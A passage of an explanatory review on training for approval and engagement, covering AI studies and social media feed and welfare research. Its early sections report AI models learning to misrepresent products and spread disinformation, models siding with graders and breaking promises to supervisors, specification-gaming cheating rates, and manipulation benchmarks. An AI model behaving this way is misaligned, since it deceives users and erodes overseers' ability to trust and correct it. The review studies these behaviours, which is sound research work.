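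For each source, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played twenty audience members, who each gave their thoughts on both versions and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience chose. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience members' thoughts. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new sources per task and had a larger model, GPT-4o, check the models' writing for problems. The table shows how often it found each problem before and after training with text feedback, with the relative change in brackets.

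| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.91% | 1.27% (+39.6%) | 2.28% | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Campaign statements with populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% (+11.9%) | 23.02% | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% (+26.8%) | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% (+16.3%) | 0.98% | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
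| Posts with disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the rises are small in absolute terms. Even the 188.6% increase is a rise from 17 to about 49 posts with disinformation out of 1,024. Qwen's 39.6% rise in misrepresentation is about four extra pitches. The only rate that fell was disinformation in Llama's posts, although those posts also became more popular.

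"Disinformation" here means any number that doesn't appear in the source, so it includes errors much milder than the word suggests. For example, one trained model put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article had reported at least 78. Misrepresentation can be more serious for a buyer. One pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description never mentioned.

The abstract of El and Zou's paper pairs some figures from different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained with the simpler method, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback. With the simpler method, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The social media figures come from the same training run, in which Qwen's posts won 57.5%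 of contests against the untrained version and disinformation rose by 188.6%.

A simulated audience might prefer different text from real people, so El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on people. They recruited participants online and asked which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy the product. Participants chose the trained model's text 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% it received from the simulated audience. The 925 choices came from only 38 people judging 49 pairs, but the significance test treats every choice as independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-value of about 0.0002 implies.

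This result supports the claim that training on simulated customers can make sales text more persuasive to real ones. It doesn't show that the text misled anyone, because participants gave only a preference, and it doesn't cover elections or social media. Most of the gain must have come from more ordinary kinds of persuasion, because the extra misrepresentation affected about 0.3% of Llama's pitches. Even if each of those had gone from an even chance of winning to a certain win, the overall win rate would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points.

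### Simulated people, small models and model judges

Both studies depend on simulated people. Williams and colleagues used a model to rate the chatbot on behalf of vulnerable users. In the overspending version of therapy talk, they told this model that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. So their experiment shows what happens if some users reward harmful advice, but not how many real users do. They argue that a small minority is enough. They also cite a concurrent study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

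The audience in El and Zou is odder, with personas that include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When plain demographic profiles replaced these biographies, the models still won more contests, and on average misrepresentation still increased by 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. The increases in misrepresentation and populist language therefore look more dependable than the effects on disinformation and unsafe behaviour.

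The simulated voters and customers also could not check facts. They saw the competing texts but not the sources, so an invented detail could win support with no risk of losing any. El and Zou point out that real people may recognise fabrication and punish it. That would help most with claims that readers can check, and least with something like a hidden booking error.

Larger models may behave differently from small ones, because they can have stronger safety training but may also be better at finding responses that score well. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still far smaller than leading commercial systems.

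Language models also did most of the scoring for harm. In a check on 100 texts, El and Zou found that GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 18 of 20 texts for four of the five problems, and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. Half the texts in that check had the problem being checked for. When fewer than 2% of texts have it, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the count. El and Zou ran the judge model three times on each set of texts, but that measures its consistency, not how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

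### Why rewarded habits spread

Each round of this training works a little like selective breeding, and researchers have begun to describe it with mathematics from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which tracks the average level of a trait in a population. If individuals pass the trait on unchanged, the equation is

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

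Here z is an individual's level of the trait, w is its number of offspring, w̄ is the average number of offspring, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. In training, the model's replies correspond to individuals and their rewards to numbers of offspring.

Suppose a booking model makes an error, and 10% of its replies hide the error and score 8, while the rest admit it and score 4. If each round of training makes replies more common in proportion to their scores, the share that hide the error rises to 10% × 8/4.4, or about 18%, because the average score is 4.4. In the following rounds it reaches 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the example shows how hiding an error can go from occasional to usual within five rounds.

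The equation doesn't distinguish traits that earn reward from traits that merely accompany them. If the replies that hide errors also happen to be more cheerful, the model will become more cheerful too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracked patterns of activity inside a model during 20 steps of training on maths problems, with reward based only on correct answers. A pattern's early correlation with reward was associated with the direction it moved, but not with how far.

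Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. *Physics of RL* had proposed something similar based on a toy model. For example, working out what the grader scores highly can earn reward on almost every task, while a trick for faking bookings earns reward only on booking tasks.

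### Pleasing a grader and harming a user

A grader is whatever scores a model's output in training, often an automatic program. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to help. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs but company leaders insist on honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped.

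The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during a training run that built up its abilities without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
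|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke the promise at close to the higher rate before it read any documents. When documents led it to believe that the grader valued honesty, it kept the promise nearly every time, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task done. The same trend appeared in harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots increasingly sided with the grader over users, company leaders or the law. Their choices changed much less when a conflict didn't involve the grader.

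It is unclear how general this finding is. The increase was weak or uncertain on some of the tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the finding and did not see the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training.

A model's habit of pleasing its grader harms users only when the grader rewards something bad for them. In the booking experiment, the user was the grader, and the harm came from what the user couldn't see. In the promise test, the same habit led the model to lie or be honest, depending on which it predicted would score well.

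In an Anthropic experiment described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model habitually cheated on graded tasks, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary version on requests unrelated to grading, and it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It complied when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. A model like this might treat most customers well but behave badly in a product that seemed to be grading it.

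### Cheating rates in late 2026

The latest models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says models often learn such cheating, a form of specification gaming, in training.

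The rates also depend on the test. Opus 5.5 again did well on CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, but it cheated 11% of the time, compared with 39% for the next best model, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The low scores suggest that developers can keep cheating rare, at least in the situations these tests cover.

Cheating can hurt a customer who pays for work the agent only pretended to do, but it isn't the same as manipulating the customer. Gray Swan measures manipulative "dark patterns" separately. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for manipulation, each in 1,000 four-turn conversations with a simulated user. A judge model scored each of 15 kinds of manipulation from 0 to 10. The four models with average totals above 30 out of 150 were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2.

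Each model in that study also received a hidden instruction that set its main objective, so the scores partly reflect how the models pursue an assigned goal. They can't show that training for approval made the models manipulative. Yue and colleagues found that the four highest scorers were among the five most capable models for which they had general ability ratings. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored significantly lower on manipulation, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative.

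## Audits and on-off experiments on live social media feeds

To learn how real people respond to feeds, researchers have to study live ones, usually without access to the ranking software. They have mostly used two methods. In an audit, they collect the posts a feed's algorithm picks for a person and compare them with a chronological feed, which lists the newest posts from the accounts that person follows. In an on-off experiment, they randomly assign people to one feed or the other for several weeks, then survey both groups.

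### Why neither design isolates the objective

A person who moves from a chronological feed to X's "For You" feed gets several changes at once. The algorithm adds posts by strangers, reorders the rest and hides some of them. It also applies safety filters and any adjustments X's owner has made. The chronological feed is itself biased towards accounts that post often. If the algorithmic feed has angrier posts, the cause might be the points the algorithm gives for replies or the added posts by strangers.

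To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would have to change only the score and keep the candidate posts, filters and predictions the same, as Li and Gao did in their simulation of X. Experiments that reorder live feeds with browser extensions come closer to this than on-off experiments do.

Both designs also miss effects the algorithm has already had on both feeds. People choose whom to follow partly based on what the algorithm has shown them, and writers who want an audience learn to write posts that rank well. The chronological feed contains those accounts and posts too, so comparing it with the algorithmic feed may understate the algorithm's full effect.

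### What Twitter's algorithm amplified

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter (now X) for their paper *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They preregistered the audit by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Their 806 participants lived in the United States, used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

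A browser extension copied the first ten posts from each participant's algorithmic feed while an overlay kept the participant from reading them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about the posts from both feeds, mixed together in random order. For each post, they said which emotions the author was expressing, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also said which way the post leaned, whether it expressed hostility to the other side, and how it left them feeling about each side.

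The table shows the main differences, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers normally vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 moves the average from the 50th percentile to about the 68th, while a difference of 0.06 moves it only to about the 52nd.

| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all posts | +0.47 |
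| Anger expressed by authors, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all posts | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political posts | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all posts | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings towards those opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers want posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Readers want posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

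The researchers had expected the algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that platforms choose algorithms in live tests that favour return visits, and that people return to feeds that make them feel good. Instead, readers felt more of all four emotions. On Twitter, at least, this slower process of choosing algorithms had not removed posts that make people angry from the feed.

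Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. But when asked what they wanted to see (their stated preferences), participants rated the algorithm's political choices below the political posts in their chronological feeds. This is direct evidence that engagement and users' considered wishes can diverge on a live product. The divergence was limited to politics, however. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so its non-political posts were probably an improvement.

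Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the content of the same posts, and its judgements followed the same pattern as the participants'. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. They also stopped to assess every post, which people rarely do while scrolling, and saw only one snapshot of each feed per session. Their worse feelings about political opponents may not have lasted until the next day.

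### Ranking the same posts by what users say they want

The researchers also used each participant's ratings of about twenty posts to construct a hypothetical third feed. They gave a post 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then selected the ten highest scorers, breaking ties at random. This comes closer to isolating the effect of the objective than the main audit does, because the pool of posts stays the same and only the ranking rule changes. However, the analysis was exploratory, and nobody used the resulting feed.

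Ranking by stated preference selected posts that were happier and less angry, sad and anxious than those Twitter's algorithm selected. They were also less partisan and less often hostile. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the ranking dropped posts by the reader's opponents, and hostility fell almost entirely because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as under Twitter's algorithm.

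In a hypothetical example, a left-wing reader's feed of twenty posts includes four attacks on the right and four on the left. The reader asks for more of the attacks on the right and none of those on the left. Ranking by this stated preference halves the number of attacks, which looks like an improvement in civility, but the reader agrees with every attack that remains. In the real data, participants felt no different about either side when posts were ranked by stated preference than when Twitter's algorithm ranked them.

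Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy. Posts could receive only three possible scores for stated preference, so many tied. Breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side greatly reduced such hostility, without giving readers more posts from their own side than Twitter's algorithm or the chronological feed did. Because tied posts have equal scores, the change did not lower the feed's stated-preference score.

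The small pool may exaggerate the problem. Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of the twenty posts for their predicted engagement, so polite posts from political opponents may have been scarce. A platform choosing from more than a thousand candidates would have more such posts to show. The effect also depends on which groups are involved. Earlier work on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference *reduced* people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may favour their own political side more deliberately, in which case asking them what they want won't remove that bias.

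### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested whether such differences change people over weeks. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. They recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to a feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

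Before the study, 76% of participants used X's default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological feed. The study therefore contains two experiments. One compares people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed on the chronological feed (1,206 people in total). The other compares people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological feed with those who stayed on the algorithmic feed (3,759 people in total).

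| Outcome, in standard deviations | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Index of all policy and news attitudes (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Switching on had statistically significant effects for the first three rows, but switching off had no significant effects in any row. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

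A shift of 0.12 moves the average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. On individual questions, people who switched the algorithm on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, but the sample is too small to be sure.

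A small sample doesn't fully explain the lack of an effect from switching off, since that group was three times as large. For the attitude index, the reported p-value implies a 95% range of roughly −0.03 to +0.06. A full reversal would have been −0.12, well outside that range.

### The accounts people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that each of several hundred participants would see in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed.

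| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The political tilt was only a few percentage points, much smaller than the loss of posts from news outlets. But people who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists, and the accounts they follow stay in their chronological feed after they switch it off. The researchers compared the chronological feeds that the two groups would have seen at the end of the study. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%, for people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm.

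This could explain the asymmetry. Long-standing users of the algorithmic feed had already followed the accounts it promoted, and they kept following those accounts after the researchers switched them to the chronological feed. The new feed changed the order of posts and removed those from accounts they didn't follow, but it still showed posts from the activists they had found most engaging.

Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so it didn't test this sequence directly. The researchers inferred persistence by comparing two groups that had chosen different feeds beforehand. The asymmetry remained after they adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics. They couldn't adjust for personality, and people who go out of their way to avoid an algorithm may react to it unusually.

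The new follows may also be too few to fully explain why the opinions lasted. Among the 556 people in the switching-on experiment whose follow lists the researchers collected, 11.7% of those with the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those without it. Some opinions may have lasted simply because people tend to stay persuaded.

Studies in which people leave a platform give the explanation some further support, since those people also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced reported net votes for Trump, though the result missed the significance threshold set in advance.

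### The null results from Meta and YouTube

In the best-known earlier experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. These users saw a substantially different mix of political content and spent less time on the apps, but the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or political attitudes over about three months.

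Meta's users had been on algorithmic feeds before the study, so it measured only the effect of switching the algorithm off. On X, switching it off had no detectable effect on attitudes either, although switching it on did. Many people took the Meta result as evidence that feed algorithms have little influence on politics, but it is also compatible with an earlier influence that lasted after the algorithm was switched off. It isn't evidence of such an influence, and Facebook in 2020 differed from X in 2023 in its owner, its users and the amount of politics on it. An experiment that switched the algorithm on for people new to Facebook would help to show whether it influences their attitudes.

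The asymmetry can't explain the null result for affective polarisation, which didn't change in either direction on X. It also doesn't explain why participants in the Twitter audit felt worse about their opponents. The results probably differ because the researchers measured different things. The audit asked participants for their reaction to each post right after they read it, whereas the experiments asked weeks later about the two sides in general. Brief hostility might fade, or it might take longer than a few months to add up. However, affective polarisation did change in an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder hostile posts on X.

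Researchers have studied whether YouTube's recommendations lead people down "rabbit holes" towards extreme videos. Milli and colleagues note that, according to later studies, viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other sites, which suggests that many were looking for them. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tested the recommender with automated viewers they call counterfactual bots. Each bot first watched the videos in a real person's history, so that YouTube would treat it like that person. Some bots then watched what the person had watched next, while others used a fixed rule to choose from YouTube's recommendations.

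On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was largest for people with heavily partisan histories. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the rabbit-hole theory, in which the recommender leads a passive viewer towards more extreme videos.

However, a bot has no opinions, so the study shows where recommendations lead but not how they affect a viewer. It also uses the person's own choices as the baseline, and earlier recommendations may have helped shape those choices, much as X's algorithm affected whom people followed. The evidence from X doesn't show that this happened on YouTube.

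### Did the algorithm seek to change anyone?

None of these studies shows user tampering, in which a system changes its users as a means of increasing engagement. A telling sign of it would be a run of posts that a user was unlikely to engage with, like the hostile posts in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, followed by higher engagement. Neither the Twitter audit nor the X experiment tested for this pattern.

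Their findings fit reallyeli's simpler explanation, that feeds show provocative posts because people respond to them. The posts that X promoted had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. If some of the most engaging accounts belonged to conservative activists, an algorithm that optimised only for the next reply or repost would still have put them in people's feeds, and the change in opinion would be a side effect. The owner's preferences could also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of optimising for engagement.

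The changes don't closely match Russell's account either, in which feeds make people more extreme. On X, opinions moved in one direction, Democrats' views hardly moved, and the gap in warmth between the two sides stayed the same. Seven weeks is a short time, so this is only weak evidence against his account.

A platform's tests can still select for an incidental change, such as new follows, if it brings people back to the app. People who switched the algorithm on used X more and followed more activists, but the experiment can't show whether following more activists made them use X more.

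It is also unclear whether the change in opinion harmed anyone. Moving towards conservative positions isn't harmful in itself, and the people who moved might endorse their new views on reflection. Their reported well-being didn't change detectably. The Twitter audit comes closer to showing harm, because users wanted the political posts the algorithm chose less than the ones in their chronological feeds.

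### Australia's opt-out law

Australia is about to offer a nationwide choice between these two kinds of feed. The government published its "My Feed, My Way" plan in September 2026 as part of a draft law called the Digital Duty of Care. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* reports that the Senate approved the bill by 36 votes to 23 on 25 November, and that the House of Representatives passed the amended version the same day. Khaama Press' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants* reports that the law takes effect 12 months after its passage and that the choice of feed is for people over 16.

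Albanese and Wells write in *My feed, My Way*, the government's announcement, that users can keep personalised recommendations in their default feed or see only the friends and creators they follow. Platforms will have to notify both new and existing users of this choice. The government did not make the follow-only feed the default, which probably matters a great deal, given that three quarters of the participants on X had been using the default feed.

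Survey estimates of how many people would opt out vary. The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds* cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations. UA.News' *Australia proposes switch to turn off algorithmic recommendations on social media* describes an Australian survey in which almost half were willing to switch them off, but about two thirds of Generation Z would keep them. Uptake also depends a lot on how easily people can find the setting. The European Union has required large platforms to offer an opt-out since 2023, but analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* say that platforms got around the rule, for example by making the option hard to find.

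The experiments suggest that opting out of the algorithmic feed has modest effects on established users. They will probably see fewer angry political posts and more posts from any news outlets they follow, and may use the app slightly less. Their political views are unlikely to change much within a couple of months, because they will still follow the accounts the algorithm introduced them to. They would have to unfollow some of those accounts to undo that part of its influence.

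New users could gain more from the choice, since they can make it before an algorithm has influenced whom they follow. Many young people in Australia should get the choice with their first account, because the country has barred under-16s from holding social media accounts since December 2025. But the larger gain is extrapolated from adults who already used X and were about 50 on average, and new users who don't yet follow anyone have a strong reason to accept recommendations.

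The experiments also can't show what would happen if millions of people opted out together. Each study moved a small number of people between feeds while everyone else carried on as before. If a large share of Australians left the algorithmic feed, local publishers and politicians would have less reason to write for it, and the posts in both feeds might change.

It is also unclear how the alternative feed will order posts. The audit and the X experiment both used a chronological feed as the alternative, but the Australian plan specifies only which accounts a feed may draw on. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the plan leaves the order of posts open, and the government is still consulting on the detailed rules. Unless those rules cover ordering, a platform could offer a feed limited to followed accounts and still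 put the posts most likely to draw a reply at the top.

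## What surveys and paid experiments say about users' welfare

Engagement scores don't measure whether people are better off for using a service. Researchers have four main ways to measure this, and they can produce opposite results for the same app.

### Four instruments

The simplest method is to ask people how happy, anxious or satisfied they feel, ideally after randomly choosing some of them to give up the service. Their answers also reflect everything else in their lives, so the effect of one app is hard to see. A simple two-group experiment needs nearly 9,000 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. These questions can also miss harms that people don't feel as unhappiness, such as poor concentration.

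A second method is to ask users about regret. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* cites a Harris Poll in which nearly half of Generation Z respondents wished that TikTok, X and Snapchat had never been invented. That is a striking answer from people who use these apps for hours a day, but they gave up nothing by answering this way, and the poll doesn't show how much they mind the apps.

Self-reports also depend heavily on the question. Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026) describes a survey of adult Instagram users in which 18% felt at least somewhat addicted, but only about 2% had symptoms that put them at risk on a clinical scale. In a follow-up experiment, thinking about their use as an addiction for two minutes made people feel less in control of it.

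Economists often prefer to ask people for the lowest payment they would accept to give up the service, and then hold them to their answer. The experimenter draws an offer at random. If it is at least as high as the figure a person named, they take the money and quit; otherwise they keep using the service. People have a reason to answer truthfully, since overstating the figure could lose them a good offer and understating it could make them quit for too little. But the figure also reflects anything that makes quitting unpleasant, such as temptation and the fear of being left out. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, reports that people would pay far less to use platforms than they demand to stop, and suggests that many may think they are wasting their time there.

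The fourth measure is people's demand for limits on their own use. Someone who pays to have an app blocked tomorrow expects that they would otherwise use it more than they now want to. But people who don't foresee their lapses won't ask for limits, and demand for limits doesn't show whether people benefit from the rest of their use.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on giving up social media. Working with Meta before the 2020 US election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of these users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so both groups knew they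 were in a study about quitting.

At the end, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. An index of the three answers improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who had left Facebook and by 0.041 for people who had left Instagram. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. For comparison, they cite an average effect of 0.27 for psychological interventions. Exploratory analysis suggested that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect.

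Participants who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other phone apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it that way. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook or Instagram with other apps. If every app harmed its users equally, the experiment would show almost no effect.

The sample also leaves out the platforms' keenest users, because it includes only people who agreed to quit for $25 a week.

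### Limits that people set for themselves

The same lead researchers had tested self-control more directly in 2020. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) summarises that experiment, in which 1,933 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants could set a daily limit for each app, which took effect the next day and which they usually couldn't override on the spot. Although they weren't paid to use the limits, 89% did, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have paid $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. This supports the assumption in the model of impulsive and reflective users that people foresee at least some of their lapses. However, the researchers had guided participants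 through setting their limits, and think that merely offering the feature would have had less effect.

A separate treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Over three weeks, they cut it by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that use is partly habit.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the reduction the limits achieved, so the estimate depends on the model as well as the measurements. The estimated effect was less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

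Cutting back improved people's well-being only modestly. In the group that researchers paid to use the apps less, an index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety didn't change significantly. In the group with limits, the index rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significant.

The researchers estimated the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They compared this with estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay. By these estimates, people use social media more than they want to and still gain a lot from it. But researchers usually estimate that value from how much people would need to be paid to leave while everyone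 else stays.

### Apps that users would pay to switch off for everyone

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. They then asked how much it would be worth to each student to have all participating students at their university, themselves included, deactivate at the same time.

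| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users want this much to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users want this much to quit if the others are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Users would pay this much for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users and non-users together would pay this much for everyone to quit | $43 | $9 |

The first and third rows show a trap. Compared with a campus where nobody uses TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off. A user who quits alone gives up another $55 and is $79 worse off. Each student is therefore better off staying than quitting alone, even though the average student would prefer that everyone left. Among users who wished the app could be switched off for their whole network, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, cited by 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram.

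The result is firmer for TikTok, where 60% of users put a negative value on the app's presence on campus, than for Instagram, where 46% did. Yet when the researchers asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it. A shared four-week break may appeal to people who wouldn't want the app to disappear for good. College students may also feel more pressure to keep up with one another than older users do. Still, only 5% of participants wanted a world without Maps, the comparison app, so they weren't just expressing a general dislike of technology.

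Neither time spent nor the payment people demand to quit is a reliable measure of welfare. Suppose a platform adds a feature that makes being a non-user $10 worse and does nothing for users. The average TikTok user would then want $65 to quit instead of $55, and would probably open the app more often. The feature would look like an improvement by both measures, even though it benefits nobody and harms non-users.

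A company's usual tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because nearly everyone's friends stay on the platform and harm to non-users doesn't appear in either group's engagement. In the deactivation experiments, too, participants left while their friends stayed, and may have missed out as a result. If the students are typical, those experiments understate how much people would gain if everyone left together.

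### Dutch teenagers over 100 days

The most detailed recent evidence on adolescents comes from a diary study, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), which followed 479 Dutch people aged 14 to 18 for 100 days in early 2023. Every evening, participants checked their phone's own record and reported how long they had spent on each of their three main platforms. They also rated from 0 to 100 how happy, how satisfied with themselves and how close to their friends they had felt. The researchers compared each teenager's heavier days with the same teenager's lighter days, so fixed differences between people, such as family background, can't explain the results.

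On days of heavier use, teenagers felt slightly worse on all three measures, but the pattern differed sharply between platforms. The table shows the change in each rating, in standard deviations, when time on the platform was one standard deviation above that person's average.

| Platform | Happiness | Satisfaction with self | Closeness to friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
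| YouTube | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Instagram | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Snapchat | +0.03 | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.09 |
| WhatsApp | 0.00 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.17 |

These differences are small. For all platforms together, the figure for happiness was −0.08. Judging by the spread of the answers, this means that teenagers rated their happiness about one point lower out of 100 on days when they used social media for roughly an hour and a half more than usual. Van der Wal and colleagues report that about 60% of the teenagers had mainly negative effects, but they counted any figure beyond −0.05 as negative, and −0.05 corresponds to less than one point on the same scale.

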